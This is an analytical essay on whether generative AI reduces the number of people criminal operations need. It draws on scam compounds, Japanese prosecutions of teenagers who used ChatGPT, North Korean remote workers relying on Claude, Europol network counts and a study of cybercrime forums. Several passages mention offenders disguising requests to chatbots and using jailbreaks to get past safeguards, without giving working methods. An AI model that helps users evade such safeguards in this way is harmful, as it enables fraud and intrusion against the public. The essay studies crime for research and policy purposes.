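Coerced workers still cost something. The company must house and feed them, pay recruiters, bribe officials and employ people to watch them. In Becker and Murphy's terms, these are unusually high coordination costs. Raids add another cost, since they can destroy equipment and remove the whole staff at once. Let *w* be what it costs to keep one worker for a month, *r* the average monthly loss from raids per worker, and *m* the monthly cost of AI that does the same work. If the AI operation runs no comparable risk of its own, replacing the worker pays when

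*m < w + r*

Suppose that a worker costs $600 a month and that a raid costs the company $6,000 per worker. With one raid every two years, *r* is $250 a month, and AI has to cost less than $850 a month per worker replaced. With a raid every six months, *r* rises to $1,000 and the limit rises to $1,600. These numbers are invented, but they show how more frequent raids can make automation worthwhile even if AI gets no cheaper. A small team with servers is also easier to hide and move than a building full of prisoners.

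In practice, the pressure has been uneven. AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reports that the Cambodian government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 sites Amnesty International identified. Survivors told OHCHR that compound operators received warnings before raids and moved people to other buildings. Where compounds are this well protected, *r* is small and informants are less of a threat.

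A crackdown can also lower *w*. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work for the US development agency in Cambodia, says the authorities arrested forced workers but left most of the owners alone (Le, 2026, *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*). The closures stranded thousands of people without money or documents, and owners now try to recruit them because they already know the work. Arresting the owners would probably reduce the number of people in scams more than releasing workers whom the owners can hire again.

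Li worries that governments may lose interest in the compounds if software replaces the workers. Governments have pressed Cambodia and Myanmar partly because their own citizens were prisoners there. Police would also have fewer escaped workers to tell them what goes on inside. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, told Ang that AI would not end trafficking, because criminal networks would use their trafficking routes for other purposes.

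### Signs of replacement in 2026

If chatbots were replacing chatters on a large scale, companies should be recruiting fewer of them, especially for the simplest work. Recruitment adverts from 2026 do not clearly show this. Cyber Scam Monitor's *Site BM28* (2026) describes an advert in Khmer for "Add Contact" work at a property in Poipet, Cambodia. That work is finding new victims, the stage where insiders reported bots. The page was published in May 2026 but does not date the advert.

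Companies have also advertised for language skills that AI should have made unnecessary. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* mentions adverts aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and other languages. Some of the adverts may be old, and others may be for phone or video work, where a worker can't paste the conversation into a chatbot.

Video work seems to pay especially well. An advert on Telegram in late October 2026 offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "model" to work nights in Pakistan. According to Le, Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has read thousands of such adverts, says they typically seek attractive women for video calls in romance scams. Face-changing software was already routine in 2025, yet somebody was willing to pay several times an Albanian operator's basic salary for a real face. As text becomes easier to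 fake, victims may insist on a call, which would increase the value of people who can take one. This would fit Becker and Murphy's prediction that better technology can increase demand for specialists.

Managers are also looking for work. Analysts at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British organization, see more people posting résumés that list the languages they speak, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have supervised. Experience managing a large team would matter less to employers who were replacing teams with software.

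Reports of AI inside scam centres mostly describe tools for human workers. In September 2026, after an operation against scam centres in Phnom Penh, Cambodian police let journalists try AI software for manipulating images. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) is about a man whose bosses gave him four days to make each of many victims fall in love. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed had spent weeks or months on this. If AI helped shorten the process, the company was using it to get more out of each prisoner without reducing their number.

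Operations seem to be getting smaller, but police pressure explains this better than AI does. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) cites Amnesty's count of 86 compounds in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, and signs that they were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. In B360 Nepal's *Intl criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia*, an analyst at the UN drugs and crime office likewise says that centres moved to villas after raids. Splitting a compound makes the average crew smaller without reducing the number of workers.

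Crime-as-a-service also makes small operations easier to start. The Vietnamese investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that a new operator once had to understand money laundering, steal account data and build a team. Chinese businesses now sell laundering, data and scripts on Telegram. Hieu estimates that setting up a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, or at most about $270 per person.

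Such crews have more reason to automate than a compound does. More of their workers apply voluntarily and expect pay, and every extra person in a rented apartment makes neighbors more likely to notice. But some of the operations that moved are still large. In October 2026, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen with running romance scams from a hotel the group had rented in June. The police estimate the proceeds at nearly $2 million, about $22,000 for each person charged.

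## Offenders without technical training: Japanese prosecutions and North Korean remote workers

The scam workers who spoke no English and left all of it to ChatGPT kept their jobs, so AI can remove the need for a skill without replacing the worker. It is harder to tell whether the same happens with programming, because investigators rarely know what an offender could do before AI. Japanese police have been unusually open about this, and news reports based on their investigations describe how suspects in several cases since 2024 learned to program and what they asked a chatbot to do.

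### A man with no IT background

One of these offenders clearly lacked training. In March 2023 an unemployed man in Kawasaki, 25 when arrested, created ransomware. According to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024), he used a home computer and a smartphone to combine information from AI systems. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), a security company's analysis of the case, notes that he had never worked in IT. He used an unofficial version of ChatGPT and hid the purpose of his questions.

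He told police that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he could do anything with AI, Arab News reports. He said in an interview with Kyodo News that the code took less than six hours, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (2024), by the blogger Dissent, cites reports that this was Japan's first conviction for a crime involving generative AI.

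The court convicted him of creating the program, which is only the coder's part of a ransomware operation. To make money, he would still have needed access to a network and a victim willing to pay. AI replaced a skill in one role, but nobody filled the other roles that a group like Conti has.

Beginners could sometimes fill that one role before AI. In June 2017 police arrested a 14-year-old from Osaka Prefecture for creating ransomware, reportedly the first such arrest in Japan. He had combined free encryption software and said it took him about three days. The boy was probably more interested in computers than the man in Kawasaki, so the difference of two and a half days between them is not an exact measure of the time AI saved. Still, the comparison suggests that the man gained less from AI than his lack of training implies.

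### Teenagers who could already program

Most of the other known offenders are much younger. The National Police Agency's *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), Japan's annual report on online threats, lists six cases from 2025 in which people suspected of unauthorized computer access had used generative AI, five of them involving teenagers. The table also includes a case from 2026.

| Arrest | Suspects | What AI helped to make | Known earlier skill |
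|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Three students, 14 to 16 | Program that ordered phone lines in other people's names | The oldest led the programming |
| August 2025 | Teenage student | Tool that selected targets | Not reported |
| November 2025 | Unemployed teenager | Fake website that collected bank passwords | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Unemployed teenager | Program that tested lists of passwords | Not reported |
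| December 2025 | Student, 17 | Program that extracted an internet cafe chain's membership data | Programming since elementary school, security award |
| December 2025 | Unemployed man in his thirties | Improvements to a fake website | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Student, 15 | Program that canceled streaming accounts | Taught himself to program in elementary school |

Teenagers were 27.8 percent of the people police caught for unauthorized access in 2024, according to national figures in Miyagi Prefectural Police's *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025). If six cases were drawn at random from that population, the chance that at least five involved teenagers would be less than 1 percent. But the agency published only an extract from its list and may have picked the most striking cases. Teenagers may also use chatbots more for everything. The number of minors caught for this offense is rising, according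 to the National Police Agency's report on juvenile crime, *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026), but that doesn't show that AI is the reason.

The agency writes that AI probably makes it easier for people without specialist knowledge to get information they could use in an attack. But the program-writing case it presents under this point involves the 17-year-old with the security award. In every case where the teenagers' backgrounds are known, at least one of them could already program.

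The three students in the first case lived in different parts of Japan and met on social media. Starting in December 2023, they obtained about 2,500 Rakuten Mobile phone lines in six months and sold them for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million, according to The Japan Times (2025). That is about $50,000, or $17,000 each if they split it equally. They bought the customers' passwords from someone on Telegram. Trend Micro and Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* both report that ChatGPT made the scheme more efficient, so it saved labor.

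The scheme depended more on a weak identity check than on clever software. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' letter of reprimand to the company, *通信の秘密の保護、漏えい報告書の提出及びコンプライアンス・リスク管理体制構築の徹底について（指導）* (2025), explains that existing customers could add a line with only their ID and password. Police later arrested two 16-year-olds who had copied the method. The National Police Agency mentions AI in the original case but not in theirs, so copying a known method may have given them the help that people often expect from AI.

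### The Kaikatsu Club breach

The 17-year-old's case also shows how a crew's known size can grow as an investigation continues. In January 2025 he allegedly extracted about 7.25 million sets of membership data from the operator of the internet cafe chain Kaikatsu Club. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he used ChatGPT to create and modify his program, and avoided direct references to cyberattacks when he asked for help. He admitted the charges and said finding weaknesses in systems was fun. At that point, police spoke of one unidentified accomplice.

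Seven months later, police had arrested an 18-year-old who began teaching himself to program in about the third grade and once came third in a security competition. He denies some of the allegations. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026), someone had shared the program in a group chat. Police believe that others may have taken part, including a boy who was in the sixth grade at the time, while a 19-year-old compiled the data. The crew may therefore have had four or more members. There is no sign that anyone misused the data. In July 2026, the 18-year-old's juvenile court hearing was still under way.

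Of the offenders in these cases, the sixth-grader is the most likely to have had no technical training. But he may have only run a program that older boys had shared, just as beginners have run other people's attack tools for decades. If so, he owed his new ability to the older boys as much as to ChatGPT.

### What AI added for the teenagers

The 15-year-old arrested in July 2026 gave the most precise account of what AI did. He is suspected of canceling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. In The Asahi Shimbun's *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, he says that he wrote the source code himself, found it too slow and completed it in another language with ChatGPT's help. Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* says only that the teenager developed the program using ChatGPT. That shorter version could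 make him seem like a beginner, although he had found a flaw in the service by analyzing its network traffic.

Such descriptions may also understate the chatbot's role. A boy who is proud of his attack has a reason to play it down, and one of the Rakuten Mobile students said he wanted attention on social media for a sophisticated scheme. The contest results are better evidence of skill because they don't depend on what the suspects told police.

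Japanese teenagers committed comparable crimes before chatbots. In 2018 an 18-year-old from Utsunomiya exploited a flaw in Monappy, an online cryptocurrency wallet, and took about ¥15 million, twice what the three Rakuten Mobile students made together. In other countries too, age and schooling are poor guides to ability. ThaiCERT's *Joint Operation Arrests Notorious Hacker "Natohub"* describes an 18-year-old suspected of attacking more than 40 organizations. Heinzl (2025) reports that one of three people charged over a hacking spree that brought in millions of dollars in ransom had dropped out of high school.

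On this evidence, AI mostly sped up the work of young people who could already program. The three teenagers whose background is unknown might be exceptions, and the models have improved greatly since most of these attacks. A beginner today could probably get a working program without understanding any of it, which was much less likely in 2023 or 2024.

AI may replace language skills more easily than programming skills. In May 2025 Indian police arrested six people suspected of defrauding Japanese victims with fake technical support. Japan's National Police Agency reports that the group used generative AI to find targets, create the pop-up warnings and translate into Japanese. Few people in India speak Japanese, so AI probably let the group reach victims it would otherwise have needed a translator to defraud, although the scheme still involved several people.

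### GTG-5004, a seller who depended on AI

Anthropic's 2025 report, the source for GTG-2002, describes a ransomware seller who seems to have had much less skill than the Japanese students. The seller, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004 and places in Britain, had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not build or repair the main parts of the software without Claude, and banned the account.

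Here AI substituted for skill in a role that used to require expertise. At Conti, coders, testers and crypters shared this work. If Anthropic is right, one person with a chatbot did enough of it to have a product to sell.

However, Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from the seller's requests, and a skilled but lazy programmer might make similar ones. The advertisement also does not show that the product worked well or that many people bought it. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* observes that AI helps criminals offer professional-looking services while hiding how little they may know. Their customers may therefore discover during an attack that the seller cannot fix a fault.

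Buyers probably gained little, because beginners could also join LockBit for $777, which is in the middle of GTG-5004's price range. The main change is that more people can now become sellers. More competition could lower prices, but it doesn't reduce the work buyers have to do after the purchase.

### How the North Korean scheme works

For years, North Korea has sent programmers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to take remote jobs under false identities. Most of them do the work they are hired for, and the government keeps most of the pay. Some also steal data and demand money for it. The scheme needs people in several countries, and US criminal cases describe their roles in detail.

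| Role | What the person does | Example from a US case | What AI can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Applies for jobs and does them, often under several names | At least 130 people at two companies | Much of the coding and English, part of the interview |
| Identity supplier | Provides a real person's name, papers or accounts | Oleksandr Didenko, who managed up to about 871 identities | Altering photos and documents |
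| Laptop host | Receives the employer's computer and keeps it online at a US address | Christina Chapman, with more than 90 laptops at home | Almost nothing |
| Launderer | Receives the pay and sends it abroad | Two New Jersey men who set up shell companies with bank accounts | Record-keeping |

One person can fill several roles. Chapman, who lived in Arizona, both hosted computers and received pay through her own bank accounts. The US Justice Department says her operation used 68 stolen identities, involved 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million between 2020 and 2023. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

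The two companies in the table provide a baseline from before AI. In December 2024 prosecutors in St. Louis charged 14 North Koreans with running a scheme that earned at least $88 million in the roughly six years to March 2023. With 130 workers, that is about $113,000 per worker per year, or $9,400 a month. Managers reportedly told each worker to earn at least $10,000 a month. Staff turnover would lower the average. Even so, trained programmers were evidently worth a lot to the regime, and it could train only a limited number of them.

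### Which skills AI replaced

AI may have loosened that limit. Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Korean workers who apparently could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude, but who still passed technical interviews and kept jobs at large American companies. Earlier workers had needed years of specialized training, according to the report.

Anthropic could see how much these workers relied on Claude but could not test their skills without it, so their dependence is easier to establish than their inability to do the work themselves. Many legitimate programmers also let a model write most of their code, and a worker with three jobs has even more reason to do so. But saving time does not easily explain the workers' simple questions about everyday English and workplace customs, so the evidence that they lacked language skills is stronger than the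 evidence that they lacked coding skills.

Interviews are a different problem because the applicant must answer immediately, usually on camera. Okta, a company that sells login security, reported in April 2025 that the people who support the workers used AI to rehearse interviews, improve applications and handle messages for many applicants at once. Handling messages this way lets each helper support more workers. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that workers used AI to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and were trying out voice-changing software. It had not yet seen them combine fake voice and video in an interview, though the technology has improved since.

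### Which people the scheme still needs

Employers send a new hire a laptop and expect it to connect from the country where the person claims to live. Someone there has to accept the parcel, plug in the computer and let the worker control it from abroad, which a language model can't do. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

A real identity can also be more useful than a convincing fake, because it comes with a work history, tax records and sometimes a cooperative owner. ImmuniWeb's *Teen Arrested For The Internet Café Operator Hack* (2025) mentions a man sentenced for helping North Koreans get US technology jobs. He appears to be a Maryland man who obtained jobs at 13 companies and let people abroad do the work. One employer checked his passport and driver's license in a video interview. He was not a software developer,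 but he had the right to work in the United States, which the actual programmer lacked.

In January 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two North Koreans and three people who had helped them get work at at least 64 US companies. The helpers outnumber the workers only because prosecutors could not name everyone who did the jobs, but counting only the workers would still understate the group's size.

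### Fewer skills, but not fewer people

The scheme's income comes from salaries, so each additional job brings in more money. If AI halves the time a job takes, the managers can keep all their workers and give each of them a second job. They have little reason to dismiss anyone, because the workers are cheap and cannot easily leave.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 workers have one job each and one host looks after their 90 laptops. If AI lets each worker hold three jobs, there are 270 laptops and the scheme needs three hosts. If AI also lets the scheme employ another 90 people who could never have passed a technical interview alone, there are 180 workers, 540 laptops and six hosts. The crew could therefore grow from 91 people to 186 because the work had become easier. The scheme could instead keep its original income with 30 workers and one host, but only if the regime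 preferred a smaller staff to more money.

The security company CrowdStrike found that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the year to mid-2025, 220 percent more than in the previous year, which implies an earlier figure of about 100. The increase could reflect a larger workforce, more jobs per worker, or better detection by CrowdStrike. In 2024 a UN panel cited an estimate of about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea, which is too rough to show a change of a few hundred people.

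Growth would also expose the scheme to more arrests. The workers are mostly in countries that will not extradite them to the United States, but many of the hosts live in the United States. Every few dozen extra laptops require another host whom the police can reach and who may be willing to testify about the others in the scheme.

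## Europol's counts of criminal network members in 2024 and 2026

We can tell whether the typical crew is getting smaller only by counting many crews in the same way at different times, not from individual cases. The closest thing to such a count in Europe is a pair of reports by Europol, the EU's police agency, on the criminal networks that most threaten the EU. The 2024 report put their membership at more than 25,000, and the 2026 report put it at more than 400,000. Most of the difference comes from a few enormous networks and a change in the counting rule, so we can learn very little about ordinary crews from it.

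### How a network gets onto the list

National authorities nominate the networks. According to DW, all 27 EU member states and 17 partner countries contributed to the 2024 list. Each country decides how many networks to nominate and which criteria to use, based on its own priorities. Europol then adds information from investigations it supports, which numbered more than 4,000 in 2025.

Europol listed 821 criminal networks in 2024 and 731 in 2026. Only 198 are on both lists, so 623 of the 2024 networks (76 percent) dropped off and 533 of the 2026 networks are new.

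A network can drop off Europol's list without any police action. It may have dissolved, changed its form or gone quiet, and some countries may have tightened their criteria. If a country sent no update on a network, Europol treated it as no longer among the most threatening. *Organised crime in the EU* (Schröter, 2026) nevertheless describes around 80 percent of the 2024 groups as neutralized. It also quotes Jürgen Ebner, a senior Europol official, who said that the shorter list does not mean organized crime has declined and "simply reflects what Member States are seeing in their investigations".

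Most of the 533 networks new to the second list existed before the first one came out. Europol found that nearly 80 percent of the 731 networks, or about 580, had been active for at least three years. Even if those include all 198 persistent networks, the other 380 or so must be new to the list.

The list also excludes people who work alone, because they are not networks. The smallest network on it has two members. If AI let one offender do the work of a crew of five, the crew would disappear from the list and the lone offender would not be added. The average size of the remaining networks would then rise, even though crime had become less labor-intensive.

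### From 25,000 members to 400,000

In 2024, news outlets such as DW reported that the networks involved about 25,000 people. In June 2026, Euronews reported over 400,000 members (Hess, 2026), and CDE Almería's *New analysis on the EU's most threatening criminal networks* presented the same total as a sign of the threat's scale. A reader comparing the coverage from the two years would conclude that membership had grown sixteenfold.

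Part of the increase is explained by Europol's exclusion of every network with 1,000 or more members from its 2024 count as an outlier, according to an endnote in the 2026 report. With those networks included, the 2024 total would have been almost 80,000.

The two versions of the 2024 total differ by about 55,000 members, who belonged to the networks that one version omits. Each of those networks had at least 1,000 members, so there were at most about 55 of them. Under 7 percent of the networks therefore had more than two-thirds of the members, and the others averaged 30 to 33 members each.

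Europol attributes the rise in its 2026 total mainly to a handful of online fraud and cyber-attack networks "with over 100 000 members". This probably means over 100,000 members each, because a combined 100,000 would explain less than a third of the increase. Three networks of that size would account for about three-quarters of all the members counted in 2026.

| | 2024, as first published | 2024, restated | 2026 |
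|---|---|---|---|
| Networks on the list | 821 | 821 | 731 |
| Networks with 1,000 or more members | Left out of the total | Included | Included |
| Total members | Over 25,000 | Almost 80,000 | Over 400,000 |
| Mean members per network | 30 to 33 | About 97 | About 547 |

Most networks are far smaller than the mean of 547 members. Europol states that most have no more than 50 members, so the median is also no more than 50, less than a tenth of the mean. The smallest 366 networks make up a majority of the list, but together they have at most 18,300 members (366 × 50), under 5 percent of the total.

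The mean is also a poor way to detect change. If one country withdrew a single network of 100,000 members, the mean would fall from 547 to about 411. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of the networks have 20 members on average and that AI halves each one. This would be a huge change in how criminals work, but it would remove only 5,000 people, so the median would halve while the mean would fall only to 540.

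It is also unclear who belongs to the giant networks, because Europol doesn't name them or define a member. Its chart of network sizes counts "suspects" instead. The biggest scam compounds in Southeast Asia hold tens of thousands of workers, so a single fraud crew of more than 100,000 is hard to believe. The figures may include customers, registered users or loosely connected followers.

In one of the report's examples, a man in China allegedly ran more than 373,000 fraudulent websites and made over €345,000 from about 10,000 customers. That operation has one member if only the man running it counts, and about 10,000 if his customers count too. Europol does not say how it counted him or whether he is on the list.

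Europol acknowledges that a network's exact size is hard to determine, because many networks consist of semi-independent cells and hire specialists who also work for others. Counting the crew, its hired labor and the wider supply chain separately would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Size and structure by type of crime

The approximate numbers of networks below are based on the share Europol gives for each area of crime. Europol shows average size only in a graphic with a scale from 1 to 20,000 and no figures, so the last column relies on remarks elsewhere in the report.

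| Main activity | Share of networks | Approximate number | What is known about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trafficking | 36.3% | 265 | No figure |
| Several main activities | 23.3% | 170 | Latin American cartels have 1,000 to 20,000 members |
| Fraud, online and offline | 16.4% | 120 | A few online networks are extremely large |
| Organized property crime | 7.9% | 58 | No figure |
| Money laundering for other networks | 2.6% | 19 | Usually centered on one or two core members |
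| Cyber-attacks | 1.9% | 14 | Small core groups, but some extremely large memberships |

Averages by crime area would have the same outlier problem as the overall mean. The cyber-attack category has only 14 networks, so one network of 100,000 members would raise its average above 7,000 even if the other 13 had almost no members.

Europol describes ransomware networks, by contrast, as directed by a small number of offenders, who may recruit developers, intruders and system administrators while outsourcing accounting, recruitment and human resources. Conti did its own hiring, so a group that buys these services would need fewer members than Conti for the same output, whether or not it uses AI.

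Of the roughly 120 fraud networks, 51 commit online fraud, mostly by phishing. These 51 divide their work in different ways. Phishing networks switch between schemes and can buy the data and tools they need. Most investment fraud networks run the whole operation themselves, as the Albanian call centres did, because this kind of fraud needs its own infrastructure and dedicated staff. The average size of the 51 networks could therefore fall just because countries nominated more phishing networks.

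Europol's 2024 list contained almost no cybercrime networks, and most of the online networks on the 2026 list are newly reported. Europol says this could reflect a greater threat, more attention from national authorities, or both. The giant networks are also involved in online crime, so much of the increase in membership may have come from some countries deciding to start nominating online groups.

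The share of networks with a hierarchical structure rose from 57 percent of 821 to 64 percent of 731, but their number stayed at about 468. The higher share therefore does not by itself show that criminals are building larger, more corporate organizations. It rose because the number of other networks fell from about 353 to 263, which fits Europol's finding that the networks that dropped off were more often loosely organized.

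The networks that stayed on the list are also larger than the rest. If small, loose groups are easier for police to break up, enforcement raises the average size of the remaining networks, even if none of them recruits anyone.

Both lists also came out after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they provide no baseline from before generative AI. Comparing them could at best capture the effect of two years of improvement in the models, but it can't isolate that effect because the criteria changed and the lists don't define a member or record which networks use AI.

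### Europol's claims about AI

Europol's network report nonetheless states that AI makes it easier to enter organized crime, speeds up criminal operations and "exponentially increases their scale". Europol's 2026 internet crime assessment adds that offenders increasingly commit crimes without being directly involved. It predicts that an "autonomous digital workforce" will replace labor-intensive operations in fraud, which would save a great deal of labor.

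The evidence for these claims is thin. The network report doesn't give the number of networks that use AI or compare their staff with that of other networks. Its case examples of online fraud and cyber-attacks don't mention AI, and the only sources it cites on AI are other Europol assessments. The internet crime assessment relies mainly on qualitative information from major investigations that Europol supported in 2025. Its section on automation and AI cites only an article about malicious language models by the security research group Unit 42. The only case involving AI that it presents in detail is about synthetic images of child abuse, not fraud or intrusion.

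Europol's assessment reports that AI helps fraudsters write code and produces conversation scripts for call centre operators. It also reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human operator takes over. If so, bots are handling first calls in phone fraud, as they have begun to handle opening messages in the scam compounds. This could eliminate jobs, because people used to make those calls. But Europol doesn't estimate how many centres use such bots or mention any that now employ fewer callers, and a centre could equally well keep its staff and reach more victims.

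The assessment is inconsistent about AI agents. In its chapter on fraud, Europol calls them "a developing driver for crime", but in its outlook it writes, without naming a case, that criminals have already begun using agents that can carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. The one-person intrusion campaigns of 2025 and 2026 support the stronger claim for much of the technical work, but not for collecting the money.

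The same assessment gives other explanations for the growing scale of fraud. One is the SIM box, a device that holds hundreds of SIM cards and lets fraudsters send messages or register accounts in bulk. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who had rented out a SIM box service with at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol believes that most online fraud now relies on large collections of SIM boxes. Another explanation is advertising on large online platforms, which lets fraudsters reach victims in many countries. Neither method requires generative AI, so an increase in scale alone is not evidence that AI had an effect.

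The small size of a crew, such as the seven Latvians, is weak evidence of how much labor an operation needs. Europol notes that the service relied on a well-organized network to acquire SIM cards in many countries, and the people in that network may not be among the seven.

Europol's claims may still be correct. Scam workers told researchers that they used ChatGPT to write in languages they did not know, which is consistent with lower barriers to entry. But neither lower barriers nor greater scale requires smaller crews, and Europol doesn't claim that crews are shrinking, apart from its forecast of a digital workforce.

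### What the dataset could show

Europol could make the two lists much more useful with information it probably already has. The simplest step would be to publish the 2026 total without networks of 1,000 or more members. If that total were again about 25,000, the remaining networks would average roughly 35 members, close to the 2024 average, and the apparent sharp rise in membership would disappear.

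Medians by crime area would be better still, provided that countries agreed on who counts as a member and which networks to nominate. Burglary could then serve as a comparison for online fraud, because AI can write to fraud victims but can't break into a house. If the median online fraud network shrank from 40 people to 25 while burglary crews stayed the same size, AI would be a plausible cause. Raids on call centres or the growth of rented services could also explain the difference, so Europol would also need to record which networks use AI and what they buy from others.

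Some categories would contain few networks. If the 14 cyber-attack networks were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for their median size would run from the third smallest network to the third largest. The 51 online fraud networks would give a more useful estimate.

Another option is to compare the member counts of only the 198 persistent networks in 2024 and 2026, so that changes in which networks are listed would not affect the result. But these networks are mostly old, large and hierarchical, and fewer of them commit fraud, so they may be among the last to replace people with software.

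Europol would also have to publish what each network earns, since a headcount alone doesn't show whether proceeds per member have risen. The 2026 report mentions an investment fraud network that caused an estimated €282 million in damage, but not how many people worked for it.

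## Cybercrime forums: what offenders say about AI and skill

Europol's lists leave out people who work alone, but many of those people use cybercrime forums to swap advice, sell tools and look for work. Their posts can show whether offenders find that AI makes up for skills they lack, and which skills they still pay for, but not how many people an operation needs. The most thorough study of such posts is by Hughes and colleagues, who read thousands of conversations from the years since ChatGPT's release.

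### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios, the most and least disruptive outcomes they could expect. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from the science fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, one person could run a "gang in a box". Even that would not remove human labor entirely, because someone would have to maintain the improvised tools when they break or when police, technology companies or rival offenders force changes. Offenders would also compete harder for the same hijacked computers, servers and customers.

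"Vibercrime" describes offenders adopting coding assistants piecemeal. Skilled coders become modestly more productive, though they spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work. One coder can maintain software for several groups. Beginners also start selling software, and the market fills with unreliable products that their sellers don't understand.

Hughes and colleagues treat Vibercrime as the minimal case because criminal businesses keep their basic structure. Yet they expect it to lower the skill barrier and then bring "a drastic reduction in the number of staff needed" to start and expand a criminal business. Crews could therefore shrink in both scenarios, so evidence that the market still works as before would not show that crews have stayed the same size.

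### What the researchers read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 97,895 threads that started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. A topic model, software that groups texts with similar content, identified 122 topics in these threads, and the researchers analyzed 11 about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in a month. These counts are too low because the software left many threads ungrouped, including 43.7 percent of those on six boards devoted to AI.

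Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and periods and another 300 at random from the topics. A language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random samples were essential because the model selected mostly threads about AI coding, which is a small part of what forum members do with AI.

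The language model had also labeled 106 threads as describing how AI helped someone overcome a barrier, and 244 as describing a change in how someone worked. When the researchers read the threads, they found that about 80 percent were relevant but that the specific labels were almost always wrong, so they pooled the selected threads and ignored the labels. An earlier check of 100 threads had not revealed the problem because fewer than five of them had either label. Accurate labels would have been the study's most direct evidence of skill substitution and labor saving.

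The 106 threads do not prove that AI rarely helps anyone overcome a barrier. The findings on skill depend on how the two researchers interpreted the threads and include no count of offenders who succeeded or failed with AI.

They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. The language model had selected 548 of these, or 95 percent, compared with 81 percent of the original sample, so the extension is weaker evidence about ordinary forum members. The new total implies about 11,000 AI-related threads a month in 2026, up from about 2,600 before. Some of that increase could come from changes in the collection, and words like "prompt" also appear in threads unrelated to AI.

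### Who gained from AI up to 2025

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI let beginners commit crimes they could not commit before. Beginners already had ready-made scripts, and running one took less knowledge than repairing code from a chatbot. One forum member explained that people who don't know how code works can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask for a fix. Experienced members often mocked people who posted their attempts to write criminal tools with AI.

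Forum members who could already program reported that AI saved them time. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked immediately. But most of these stories were about day jobs and hobbies, and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. Some experienced members also worried that they were losing their skills by relying on AI.

AI spread furthest in businesses that already depended on volume, such as ad-funded websites full of filler text, networks of fake social media accounts, and romance fraud. Each page or contact earns so little that these schemes needed automation long before ChatGPT. AI made it cheaper to produce more, but the extra supply lowered the return on each item. A scheme that earns a few hundred dollars a week can hardly support a crew, so there were few people for AI to replace.

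Some members thought the flood had made real people more valuable. One advised a seller of sexual chats, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that fact and charge more. Scam companies also advertise for people to appear on video calls, which is consistent with this view.

AI companies' safeguards also slowed offenders down. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Many turned to slower, less capable models that they could run on their own computers. Safeguards aren't meant to block routine programming, so they probably held back beginners who wanted malware more than coders who wanted help with ordinary software.

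### AI coding becomes common in 2026

From January 2026, offenders began using AI, mainly Claude, to write code on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that a criminal business needs. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, therefore fits the posts up to 2025 better than the later ones.

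Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI without expertise. But others announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that it earned nothing. Many reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs. In one typical thread about personal finances, members said they supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

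Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding still works only for people who already have skills. The falling prices raise some doubt about this, because they could mean that beginners can now write acceptable code. But prices would also fall if each skilled coder produced more, or if programmers who had lost legitimate jobs came looking for work. In all three cases, coding skill has become less scarce, and finding customers is a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

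Cheaper coding could lead a crew to dismiss its coder, or let it afford one for the first time. If a freelancer who used to serve five crews now serves ten, the supply chain needs fewer people but no crew gets smaller.

### Does silence mean that AI failed?

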